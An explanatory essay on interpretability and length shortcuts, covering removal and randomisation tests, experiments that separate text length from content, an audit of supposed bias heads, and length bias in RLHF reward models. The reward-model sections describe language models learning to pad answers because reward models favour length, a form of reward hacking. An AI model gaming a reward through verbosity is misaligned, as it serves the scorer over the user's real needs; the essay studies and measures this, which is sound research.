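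Explanations of untrained networks also scored well on a removal test. Zafar and colleagues tested BERT on film-review sentences, replacing tokens with an "unknown" symbol, starting with the highest-scoring, until the predicted class changed. With Kernel SHAP, this took 22% of the tokens for the trained network and 26% for the untrained one. With random rankings, it took 61% and 49%. A random network also responds to some tokens more than others, and a faithful method should identify them, although the researchers count the result for the untrained network as a failure. A good removal score therefore isn't evidence that the network has learned the task.

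### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 places with no connection to the photographs will pass by chance.

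*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Its first example is a BERT model with entirely random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its internal vectors over the tokens of each sentence. Some components of these averages correlated with sentiment at the 5% level. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the vectors, also predicted sentiment with some success, although the network had learned nothing. The paper concedes that a standard correction would remove the correlations.

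In the second example, with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the normal, trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies. Random layers scramble the words without erasing them, so the probe can probably learn by itself which words are positive. Being able to read something from a network's vectors therefore doesn't show that training put it there or that the network uses it. For example, an average of token vectors carries some information about how many tokens there are, so a probe that finds length in a classifier's vectors would not prove that the classifier bases its decisions on length.

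The paper proposes comparing each finding with the results of the same analysis on deliberately chosen alternative networks. If $T$ measures how well an explanation fits and there are $B$ alternatives, then

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of alternatives with } T \text{ at least as high as the network's}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 alternatives, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a finding has to beat all of them to pass the 5% threshold. The alternatives can be randomly initialised copies, partly trained networks, networks with a few randomised layers, or networks trained on shuffled labels. Each is a test of a different question, so the paper recommends that researchers report which they chose.

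### Several explanations for the same evidence

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the deeper problem is that the evidence often fits several incompatible explanations, so more data of the same kind can't decide between them. Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a paper from the same research unit, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such explanations in a network small enough to search exhaustively.

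The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to calculate this is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check for "first but not second" or "second but not first". The researchers found 85 parts of the network that each produced the right answers without the rest. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these parts as a logical operation such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per part.

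That gives more than 45,000 explanations for a function with four possible inputs. The number is high partly because Méloux and colleagues count the same calculation as a different explanation when it occurs in different neurons. They also admit that such tiny networks differ drastically from large language models. But more than one explanation remained even after they chose the simplest, so needless complexity isn't the whole problem.

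*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an even smaller example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Someone who switches off either neuron finds that the other is enough to explain every output. To discover that both matter, one has to set each neuron to 1 while the input is 0.

A length gap in the data makes it similarly unclear whether the model uses the words or the number of tokens. Baillargeon and colleagues resolved this ambiguity with the reversed-length test.

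### Would these tests catch a length-reliant model?

The invented classifier has one weight for length, 0.1, and a tiny weight of +0.001 or −0.001 for each word. Suppose we replace them all with random numbers. Under masking, the heat map shows only the word weights, and the new ones are unrelated to the old, so the rank correlation between the two maps is about zero. The method therefore passes the test, even though its map of the original classifier didn't show the effect of length. The test confirms that the map depends on the word weights, but those weights hardly affected the original classifier's decision.

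| Explanation | Heat map after the weights are randomised | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Masking scores, invented classifier | Unrelated word scores | Pass |
| Deletion scores, invented classifier | A different equal share for each word, plus unrelated small differences | Pass by rank correlation |
| Deletion scores, same classifier without word weights | Still the same score for every word | Fail if colours show only the size of scores |
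| Attention weights, two-way counting LSTM | Different arbitrary weights | Pass |

The third row is a uniform map, which is correct for a model that responds only to length. Randomising the length weight changes the score that all words share, but the map looks the same once scores are scaled to the strongest word. Both maps then have zero variance and the same average, so each factor in the similarity index is 1. The test would reject this correct map because the right answer is the same for the trained and the random model, a problem Yona and Greenfeld identified. The attention weights in the last row pass easily, although they had no influence on the output.

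Shuffling the labels would give a similarly reassuring result. If we shuffled the labels of the Amazon reviews with the length gap, length would no longer predict them, and a network could fit them only by memorising reviews from their words. Its heat maps would probably differ from the original network's, so the method would pass the test. But with colours scaled to the strongest word, both networks' maps could show a mix of positive and negative words, and a reader couldn't tell which network had used the words.

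These tests detect faults in the explanation method, whereas reliance on length is a fault in the model. If guided backpropagation produces the same map for a trained and a random network, the developer needs a different method, because retraining the classifier won't help. When LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting", the method worked and the classifier needed correction. Baillargeon and colleagues' experiment with random vectors could reveal what the model had learned to use because it randomised the inputs instead of the weights. With length, a developer may have both a model that ignores the words and a method that can only score words. Passing the randomisation test is therefore at most necessary for a sound method, and the uniform map shows that it is necessary only when the correct explanation should change.

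The comparison with alternative networks could be more useful if it tested the suspicion that the classifier relies on text length. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't suggest this, but one could train 20 networks on the same labels and text lengths with every word replaced by a random one, so that they could learn only length. If removing the highlighted words affected the classifier being tested no more than it affected these 20, the removal score would be no evidence that the classifier uses the content of the text. The invented classifier would probably fail this comparison, because when words are deleted, its removal score comes almost entirely from the text getting shorter. It would outscore a randomly initialised network much more easily, because such a network hasn't even learned to use length.

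## Which experiments separate length from content?

To test whether a classifier relies on length, an experiment has to vary the length and content of texts separately. In some collections the two vary together, so a model that relies on length can give the same answers as one that relies on content.

### Three models that agree on typical texts

Suppose that the positive reviews in a collection are usually long and the negative ones usually short. Let $L$ be 1 for a long review and −1 for a short one, and let $C$ be 1 for positive wording and −1 for negative wording. Three invented models compute these logits:

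- length-reliant: $3L + 0.1C$
- content-reliant: $0.1L + 3C$
- mixed: $L + 2C$

| Model | Long, positive | Short, positive | Long, negative | Short, negative | Effect of length | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-reliant | 3.1 | −2.9 | 2.9 | −3.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Content-reliant | 3.1 | 2.9 | −2.9 | −3.1 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| Mixed | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

An experiment can measure the effect of length by comparing a long and a short review with the same wording, and the effect of content by comparing positive and negative wording at the same length.

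All three models give about 3 to long positive reviews and about −3 to short negative ones, so distinguishing them requires less typical reviews, namely short positive and long negative ones. The mixed model classifies all four kinds correctly even though length moves its logit by 2, so accuracy on these reviews doesn't reveal the effect of length. If the wording is only faintly positive, say $C = 0.4$, the mixed model gives a short review −0.2 and misclassifies it. It therefore helps to compare logits as well as predicted labels, and to include some reviews with lukewarm wording.

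### Predicting the labels from length alone

The simplest test is to fit a classifier that receives only the number of tokens. Baillargeon and Lamontagne chose their cut-offs for reviews by finding the length that gave such a classifier the best accuracy, which was 92 tokens for Amazon and 127 for Yelp. A small decision tree would be safer, because a single cut-off isn't always enough. In their altered version of MNLI, for example, the neutral pairs had 32 to 45 tokens, between the lengths of the other two classes.

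In the unaltered Yelp reviews, the lengths of the two classes overlap by almost 90%, so no rule based on length can be right much more than 56% of the time. RoBERTa scored 97.6% on these reviews after ordinary training, so it can't have relied mainly on length. After training on reviews with a length gap between the classes, it scored 56.0% on the unaltered ones, almost exactly the limit for a rule based on length.

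A high score for the length classifier shows that a model could succeed by using length, not that it does. Suppose the length classifier and the model are each right on 90% of the texts, and the model ignores length completely. If their errors are unrelated, they will still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the texts. It is more useful to compare them on the texts that the length classifier gets wrong. A model that ignores length should still be right on about 90% of those, while a model that relies on length should be right on hardly any. But there may be few such texts, and they may be unusual in other ways.

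### New words, same length

The next step is to replace the words, most simply with random ones, while keeping the number of tokens the same. The invented classifier from the earlier sections, whose logit is 0.1 × (number of words − 50) plus tiny word scores, gives any 80 words a logit between 2.92 and 3.08 and any 20 words a logit between −3.02 and −2.98. One meaningless text proves little, since every model outputs an answer for any input. But if the answer changes from negative to positive as the meaningless text gets longer, length is enough to change it.

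Length might still matter only when the words give no evidence. With random words, $C$ is about 0, so the mixed model outputs 1 for long texts and −1 for short ones. It would seem to rely entirely on length, even though it follows the wording of every clearly positive or negative review.

Replacing a review with a real one of the same length and opposite sentiment avoids this problem. The logit changes by 0.2 in the length-reliant model, 4 in the mixed model and 6 in the content-reliant model. Real reviews also resemble the model's training data more than random words do. But two reviews differ in topic and style as well as sentiment, so a large change shows that the content matters but not which part of it.

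### Same content, new length

Changing the length of a text without affecting its content is harder, but one option is to add neutral filler. To study how language models reason over longer inputs, *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024) expanded each problem to about 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. It added copies of the key paragraphs, similar paragraphs, or unrelated passages from books. It also varied where the key paragraphs appeared within the filler, so that their position didn't always change with the length.

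Adding filler to test the effect of length has a serious side effect, because it can also change the position of the content. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) examined how neurons respond to programming statements and compared each reading with reference values for the same part of the prompt. Filler placed before a statement moved it to a later part in 54% to 98% of prompts, depending on the statement, so its readings were compared with different reference values. With the original reference values, the measured sensitivity to length fell by a median of 26%. For two of the eight statements that had seemed sensitive to length, it fell below 5%. In a classifier, putting filler before some texts and after others would help separate the effects of length and position.

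Adding ordinary padding tokens may not change the length that the model processes. Software uses these tokens to make texts in a batch equally long, and normally sets the model to ignore them. With this setting on, even a model that relies completely on length could give the same answer however much padding someone adds. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) had to override the setting before adding up to 128 padding tokens, so the model received a kind of input it was not trained on.

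*Duplicating* a review's text adds no new information, but it can strengthen the evidence already there. If a model ignores length and adds up the sentiment of the words, its score would go, for example, from 2 to 4 on a positive review and from −2 to −4 on a negative one. If a model treats length as a sign of the positive class, its score would rise on both. The experiment therefore needs reviews of both classes, because both models' scores would rise on positive reviews.

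*Truncation* removes information as well as length. For example, if a review's verdict comes at the end, truncation might remove it. As with removal scores, a good control is to mask the words that truncation would remove. Both versions then lose the same words, but only the truncated one gets shorter.

Another experiment adds different kinds of text in equal amounts. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) did this to check whether its score for progress in a conversation simply rewarded long responses. Irrelevant and repetitive additions changed the score only slightly, while new, relevant information raised it much more. A score that measured only length would have risen about equally in all three cases.

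Changing a text's length or content in these experiments can make it unlike the texts the model was trained on. A small effect is easier to trust if it appears with several kinds of filler and grows steadily as tokens are added, though the output of a model with a length threshold would jump at one point instead.

### Matched and reversed test sets

The remaining tests use unaltered texts, chosen for their length. A *length-matched* set pairs each positive review with a negative one of the same length. A classifier that uses only length can't beat 50% on it, so any accuracy above that comes from content. The mixed model would score 100% on clearly worded reviews, so a perfect score doesn't prove that length has no effect.

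The reversed-length test shows how much relying on length can hurt accuracy, and it can also reveal that a model uses both length and content. Baillargeon and Lamontagne trained RoBERTa on Amazon reviews with 50% overlap, and it classified 38% of the reversed reviews correctly. A rule based only on length would have scored close to zero, so the model probably used the words too but relied more on length in many cases.

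With more than two classes, researchers can reverse the lengths in several ways. Grunenwald and colleagues divided news articles into four equal groups by length and made each group typical of one topic in the training data. They then tested each topic on articles from the length group furthest from its usual one.

Testing the same reviews at two lengths keeps differences in style between long and short reviews out of the comparison. When Baillargeon and colleagues gave the reversed reviews the familiar lengths, accuracy rose by about 83 points for their ordinary LSTM but only by about 18 points, to 82.3%, for the one trained with weight decay. These gains show the benefit of weight decay more clearly than either network's accuracy does.

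Average accuracy can stay the same even when lengthening reviews flips the model's prediction on every one of them. Suppose a length-matched set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and half of each are long. A model that relies on length calls the long reviews positive and the short ones negative, so it is right half the time. If the short reviews are all lengthened, the model calls everything positive and is still right half the time, though half its predictions have changed. Counting the changed predictions would reveal this, as would measuring accuracy for each class.

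Grunenwald and colleagues found a milder case with a different shortcut, in which actors' names hinted at whether a film review was positive. When they trained with their strongest penalty against the shortcut, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of only 4.9 points, but it fell by 14.8 points on negative reviews and rose by 5.1 on positive ones.

### Giving length its own score

A heat map could show the effect of length if length had its own score alongside those of the words. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (Lu and Datta, 2022) does something similar for word order. It treats a text of $n$ words as a game with $2n$ players, with one player for each word's presence and one for its position.

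Lu and Datta trained three networks on sequences of eight symbols. One had to recognise sequences that begin with a repeated symbol, another had to find neighbouring duplicates anywhere, and the third had to find any duplicates. All three correctly accepted sequences such as 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7, and ordinary Shapley values gave all the credit to the two 1s in each network. The new values also gave credit to the positions of the 1s in the first two networks, but not in the third, whose task doesn't depend on where the duplicates are. Lu and Datta's method rearranges words without changing how many there are, so it can't measure the effect of length, but the same idea can be applied to length.

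For length, four runs of the model are enough. One chooses a reference length, here 50 tokens, and records the logit for

- $a$: masks only, at the reference length
- $b$: masks only, at the text's own length
- $c$: the text's words, at the reference length
- $d$: the text itself

If the text is too short for $c$, masks fill the gap. If it is too long, one averages over random selections of 50 of its words. The Shapley values for length and for all the words together are then

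$$\phi_{\text{length}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(b-a)+(d-c)\big], \qquad \phi_{\text{words}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(c-a)+(d-b)\big]$$

They add up to $d - a$, the difference between the model's output and the base value.

| | Invented classifier, 80-word text | Invented classifier, 20-word text |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, 50 masks | 0 | 0 |
| $b$, masks at the text's length | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| $c$, the words at 50 tokens | 0 | 0 |
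| $d$, the text | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| Score for length | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| Score for all words together | 0 | 0 |

The explanations of the two texts now differ in their length scores, as they should. Readers can still compare individual words by their ordinary masking scores of +0.001 or −0.001. If the heat map includes a box for length and uses the same colour scale for the box and the words, the box gets the strongest colour and the words are almost blank.

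The result depends on the reference length, just as integrated gradients depend on the baseline. With a reference of 60 tokens, the base value is 1.0 and the length of the 80-word text scores 2.0. For the version of the classifier with a threshold at 50 words, the same length scores 6 with a reference of 40 tokens but zero with 60. Using several reference lengths drawn from the training data is therefore safer than using one. Reporting $b-a$ and $d-c$ separately also helps, because a difference between them means that the effect of length depends on the words, which the average doesn't show.

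A related approach assigns relevance to positions. Layer-wise relevance propagation should keep the total relevance constant as it passes from the output back to the input. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) prove that the total is not preserved in transformers that add position vectors to the tokens if those vectors receive no relevance. They therefore treat each input as a token paired with its position, and score both.

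This only partly helps with length. A network may infer length from the position of the last token, in which case the position scores could reflect it. But an attention head that measures length by giving every token the same weight needs no position vectors. In the final heat map, Bakish and colleagues also add the positive position scores to the token scores, so each token has a single colour that combines the two.

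### The bias heads that seemed to measure length

Researchers who look for reliance on length can also reach a false conclusion. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) audited a method meant to find the attention heads responsible for social bias in a language model, so that developers can switch them off. Alam suspected that the method instead found heads that respond to answer length. An experiment contradicted this suspicion, even though the evidence for it had seemed overwhelming.

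The method asks a model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, while instructing it to play a role. An answer that picks a group counts as unfair and one that declines counts as fair. The score of head $h$ for one answer is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Big[(W_h z_{r,h})\cdot \bar v\Big]_+^2$$

where $R$ is the set of answer tokens, $W_h z_{r,h}$ is what the head adds to the network's internal vector at token $r$, and $\bar v$ is a reference direction taken from the start of the answer. The $+$ means that negative values count as zero. The difference between a head's scores for unfair and fair answers gives a map of all the heads, and the method selects those that score highly for unfair answers only.

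Alam made a second map from the same scores by comparing long answers with short ones, regardless of fairness. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the two maps had a correlation of −0.950, and nine of the ten heads that scored highest for unfairness were among the ten that responded least to long answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was −0.768. The correlations are negative because unfair answers tend to be short, since naming a group takes fewer words than explaining a refusal to name one. In Qwen, unfair answers averaged 34.5 tokens and fair ones 104.8.

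Several further checks seemed to confirm the suspicion. The correlation hardly changed when the score used only the first 12 tokens of each answer, after Alam accounted for shorter answers. Among direct answers, without step-by-step reasoning, it strengthened from −0.725 to −0.970 with a milder role-play instruction. Alam describes this as a general pattern, but across all answers the correlation weakened from −0.950 to −0.828. These checks all used answers in which length and fairness were closely linked. Two maps made from the same scores will look alike if they divide the answers in nearly the same way, whatever the heads respond to.

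### Breaking the link

To separate length from fairness, Alam asked the same 60 questions with four prompts. The two original prompts asked for a direct answer or for reasoning first. The two new ones asked for a detailed explanation or for one short sentence, which produced the missing combinations of long unfair and short fair answers. Alam kept the same ten selected heads. Of the 240 answers, 220 received a label.

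| Prompt | Labelled answers | Average length in tokens | Correlation of score and length | Correlation of score and unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60 | – | −0.679 | 0.780 |
| Reasoning first | 40 | about 384 | 0.224 | 0.615 |
| Detailed | 60 | about 165 | −0.277 | 0.387 |
| One short sentence | 60 | 10 | −0.025 | 0.725 |

Across all the answers, the correlation between score and length was −0.758, which suggested that the score might depend on length. Within individual prompts, however, that correlation ranged from clearly negative to positive, while the correlation between score and unfairness was positive for all four prompts. Among the one-sentence answers, length explained 1% of the variance in the scores.

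The prompt explained 64% of the variance across all answers, while length and fairness together explained 52%. After adjusting for length and fairness, the scores across prompts were high for both the shortest and the longest answers and low for the detailed answers in between, so they did not follow length.

Pooling answers from different prompts can mislead, as in this invented example. Three answers to a terse prompt have 8, 10 and 12 tokens and scores of 6, 5 and 6. Three answers to a detailed prompt have 150, 165 and 180 tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 2. Within each prompt, the correlation between length and score is zero. Across all six answers, it is −0.97, because the prompts differ in both length and score. Anything else that differs between the prompts, such as their wording, could have caused the difference in scores.

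### What the audit leaves open

Alam's result doesn't show that the heads respond to unfairness. Among the one-sentence answers, the unfairness label matched the presence of a group's name in 59 of 60 cases, partly because the labelling rule looks for a group's name. Adding the presence of a name to length raised the explained variance from 1% to 53%, and adding the label instead raised it to 55%. These data can't distinguish whether the heads respond to the choice of a group or merely to a word such as "men". The abstract lists length among the properties that can't be separated within a prompt, but length explained almost nothing among the one-sentence answers.

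Alam's experiment also rules out length less completely than Alam suggests. The one-sentence answers varied little in length (a standard deviation of 5.6 tokens), so they can't reveal a gradual effect that would appear only between 10 and 165 tokens. The prompts also differed in wording and format as well as length, and Alam acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. A stricter test would keep the question and prompt fixed and change only the length of the answer.

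Switching heads off gave a separate reason to doubt the method. None of the sets of supposed bias heads reduced unfair answers in a usable test. In one case the unfairness rate fell by 0.127, but 31% of the answers were then impossible to classify, so the model had become less coherent rather than fairer. For comparison, Alam switched off heads selected for fair answers. In the main tests, this changed 21 answers across the two models from fair to unfair and none the other way. Because the procedure could detect an effect, the lack of improvement from switching off the supposed bias heads is more meaningful.

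The paper is a preprint by one author, who also labelled the answers used to check the automatic labels. It tests two fairly small models at reduced numerical precision, and judging by the number of answers, the experiment with four prompts seems to have used only Qwen. Alam selected heads using 60 questions, whereas the original method used 2,516. The paper also contains inconsistencies. It states a limit of 128 tokens for every answer but reports averages of 165 and 384, and it gives the correlation with unfairness among the one-sentence answers as 0.725 in one place and 0.690 in another. The exact figures therefore need confirmation, although the statistical lesson doesn't depend on them.

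Correlating a classifier's output with length can mislead in the same way. If 100 reviews include 45 that are long and positive, 45 short and negative, 5 short and positive, and 5 long and negative, the content-reliant model's output has a correlation of 0.81 with length, although the model hardly uses length. If three quarters of the positive reviews in a set of 200 are short and three quarters of the negative ones are long, the mixed model's output has a correlation of exactly zero with length, although lengthening any short review would raise its logit by 2. The correlation therefore can't show whether a model uses length. To find out, someone has to change the length and see whether the output changes.

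## Does this happen with today's language models?

Some of the models used to train today's language models respond to length, though rarely as completely as the classifiers that Baillargeon and colleagues trained on reviews with a length gap. The best evidence comes from *reward models*, which score answers so that a language model can learn to write better ones. Length also distorts tests of *hallucination detectors*, which look for false statements in a language model's answers. Most of the measurements come from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Nadaf (2026) notes in *reward-lens* that nobody outside the leading laboratories can examine the internals of the reward models those laboratories train with, so it's unclear how far the results apply to those models.

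### How a reward model scores an answer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, which would choose the next word, with one that outputs a single number. This number is the reward $r(x, y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The predicted probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

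$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 3 and 2 give 73%, and so do rewards of 103 and 102. The language model then learns to write answers that get higher rewards, even when the reward model gives them for the wrong reasons.

Suppose a reward model gives an answer 0.01 points per token and ignores the words. It would give a 300-token answer a 73% chance of being preferred to a 200-token one. As in the earlier examples, a heat map of either answer would show the same score for every token. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to write longer answers.

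Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, call length bias the most famous fault of reward models. This is the tendency to score longer answers higher regardless of how helpful they are, for which they cite Singhal and colleagues' *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of correlations with length in training with reward models. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, reward models picked the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and language models then learned to prefer the best. With the reward model FsfairX, answers became 20% longer on average for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and 28% longer for Gemma 2 (9 billion). Some of the extra text may have been useful, since both models also improved on standard tests.

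### A correlation of 0.488

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary reward model from Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 40,000 comparisons in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They tested it on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between the model's reward and answer length was 0.488. Their own method represents each answer by a small number of non-negative factors and pushes the weights of unhelpful factors towards zero. It reduced the correlation to 0.123.

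A correlation of 0.488 means that length accounts for about 24% of the variance in the rewards, but it doesn't show that length caused the differences, because the longer answers are also better formatted and the calculation combines answers to different prompts. The accuracy figures are more informative. The ordinary reward model chose the better answer in 76.4% of the easy pairs, where the better answer also has the more elaborate style, but in only 33.6% of the hard ones, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. This resembles the sharp drop in accuracy in the reversed-length test, though it is less extreme and formatting may account for part of it.

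### Correct answers, short and long

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) separated length from correctness by using school mathematics problems, whose solutions can be longer without becoming less correct. For each problem, they collected a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a much longer version of the correct one (477 words). They then tested how often five reward models preferred each correct version to the wrong solution. A model that ignores length should prefer the short and long versions equally often.

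| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Short, after correction | Long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths. But it was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was longer, so a developer who tested it only on those pairs would think it could check mathematics.

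The four newer models have the opposite problem and penalise long answers. Their developers had selected the training data to discourage a preference for length. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, close to guessing, when the correct solution was longer.

The newer models may not be penalizing length alone. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the longer versions under instructions to add explanation and context, so some may contain new mistakes or irrelevant remarks, which a good reward model should penalize. The experiment included no long wrong solutions, which would help to settle this. If the newer models penalize length itself, they should also reject long wrong solutions more readily than short ones.

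Correlating reward with length would have given a misleading picture of these models. On RewardBench 2, a broad collection of prompts and answers, the four newer models' rewards correlated positively with length, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. Yet all four penalised the longer solutions in the mathematics experiment. The tasks differ, and good answers to open questions may be longer. Combining prompts can also create a correlation, as in the bias-head audit. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the absolute correlation between reward and length averaged only 0.10 across the five models.

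The correction in the last two columns removes one direction from the reward model's internal vectors. Fein and colleagues averaged the vectors for the long correct solutions, subtracted the average for the short ones, and scaled the result to a length of 1. With this direction as $p$, they replaced each vector $h$ with

$$h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

so that nothing in $h$ points along $p$ any more. This is better evidence than merely reading length from the vectors, because it shows that the rewards depend on the removed direction. That direction may also include other differences between the two versions, such as a more explanatory style. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correction reduced the gap between short and long solutions from 25.0 to 6.4 points. DeBERTa was left at 46.6%, which suggests that it had little except length to go on.

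### Rewriting one property at a time

A more general method is to rewrite an answer so that one property changes and check whether the reward changes too. But a rewrite also changes other properties. According to *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), RATE (Reber and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this with a second rewrite.

An invented example shows why this helps. A long answer has a reward of 3.0, of which length contributes 1.0. Any rewrite tidies the wording, which adds 0.5. Shortening the answer therefore gives a reward of 3.0 − 1.0 + 0.5 = 2.5, which is only 0.5 below the original, so this comparison finds half the true effect of length. Lengthening the shortened answer again raises its reward to 3.5. The two rewrites differ by 1.0, the true effect, because both have tidy wording. This works only if the second rewrite adds no further polish. If it added another 0.5, the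 estimate would be 1.5.

With RATE, someone has to choose the property to test. RewardExplainer instead trains a language model to suggest why one answer gets a higher reward than another. The model describes behaviours more pronounced in the higher-scoring answer. Another language model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the lower reward should rise and the higher one should fall. Further training uses explanations that pass both tests as good examples and those that fail as bad ones.

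He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 new pairs of answers, with three explanations for each pair. For the reward model FsfairX, 48% of the best version's explanations passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's and 32% of those from the same explainer before it had learned from the reward model's reactions. The training helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one test.

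An explanation in words can identify length as a factor, but a heat map cannot. Using 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six possible biases, including "verbosity padding". Their example is an answer that predicts an accuracy of about 70% and then repeats the prediction in other words.

But if a reward model relied on length, almost any explanation could pass, because adding a behaviour usually lengthens an answer and removing one usually shortens it. The reward would rise and fall as predicted even if the explanation concerned friendliness or technical vocabulary. He and colleagues instruct the rewriting model to preserve length, but that is difficult when the model has to add something. Of the six rewrites they print to illustrate the biases, five are longer than the original sentence. A useful control would add the same number of neutral words,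 just as removal tests need a control that deletes random words.

He and colleagues also retrained the reward models on worse answers to which they had added the biases. RM-Mistral-7B's score on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the biases.

### Looking inside the reward model

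Nadaf's reward-lens, a software library, divides the reward among the parts of the network instead of the tokens. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's final vector, and that vector is the sum of what each layer has added. The reward therefore splits exactly into

$$r = w^\top h_0 + \sum_{\ell} \big(w^\top a_\ell + w^\top m_\ell\big) + b$$

where $w$ contains the weights of the last layer, $h_0$ is the starting vector, $b$ is a constant, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $\ell$ add.

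An exact division can still hide how the network uses length. Suppose an early attention head measures the length and stores it in a part of the vector to which $w$ gives zero weight, and a later layer converts it into reward. The division attributes the whole effect to the later layer and none to the head, even though removing the head would stop the reward from depending on length.

To check which parts matter, Nadaf replaced each part's output for the preferred answer with its output for the other answer, a method known as *activation patching*. In an earlier version of the Skywork reward model, the last feed-forward layers had the highest scores in the division, but replacing the early layers changed the reward most. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 for this model and −0.03 for another called ArmoRM. These figures are rough because Nadaf used only one pair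 of answers in each of three categories, but they are still a good reason not to treat a high score as proof that a part matters.

The library's own length test used only three pairs of answers, too few to be conclusive. In that test, the Skywork model seemed to penalise length and ArmoRM to ignore it. A second experiment suggested the opposite for Skywork, because adding a direction for verbosity to the model's internal vectors raised the reward. But adding either the confidence direction or the hedging direction also raised it, although these two should be near opposites, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of verbosity in particular.

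None of these comparisons includes a heat map of token scores. He et al. compare RewardExplainer with GPT-4o and with an older method that varies properties from a fixed list, and Nadaf compares patching with scores for parts of the network. So we can't tell from their results how many faults a developer would miss by using a heat map instead.

### When length carries information

Longer answers may deserve higher rewards. If a user asks for three causes of the First World War, an answer with three causes will be longer than an answer with one. A reward model that only counted correct causes would give the longer answer a higher reward without measuring length.

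Removing every correlation with length would damage such a model. Suppose each cause in an answer earns a reward of 1 and takes 50 words. Answers of 50, 100 and 150 words then earn 1, 2 and 3. After fitting a line to reward against length and subtracting it, all three answers score zero, so the scores no longer distinguish a complete answer from an incomplete one.

Fein and colleagues therefore aim for reward models that don't prefer a wrong answer just because it is verbose, rather than for rewards that are unrelated to length. This standard is sensible for mathematics, where correctness is easy to check, but harder to apply to advice or essays.

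Shinoda and colleagues provide evidence on the drawbacks of corrections. A *length penalty* subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character. A regression method estimates the usual reward for each length and subtracts it. Their own method finds neurons whose activity correlates with length or with one of four other style features, and fixes each neuron's activity at its median. The table gives the accuracy of FsfairX in per cent on RewardBench, split by whether the better answer is longer or shorter, and on RM-Bench.

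| Correction | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.14 | 77.93 | 88.43 | 49.82 | 71.33 |
| Length penalty | 93.45 | 85.12 | 82.39 | 59.55 | 73.02 |
| Regression | 93.45 | 85.95 | 59.64 | 80.07 | 71.28 |
| Fixed neurons | 95.25 | 78.02 | 88.95 | 49.04 | 71.24 |

On RM-Bench, the regression method reversed the bias instead of removing it. Accuracy fell by 29 points on pairs where the better answer was more elaborate and rose by 30 where it was plainer, while overall accuracy hardly changed. On RewardBench, the same correction lowered accuracy by less than two points where the better answer was longer and raised it by eight where it was shorter. Correcting for length can therefore reduce accuracy, but how much depends on how often longer answers are really better.

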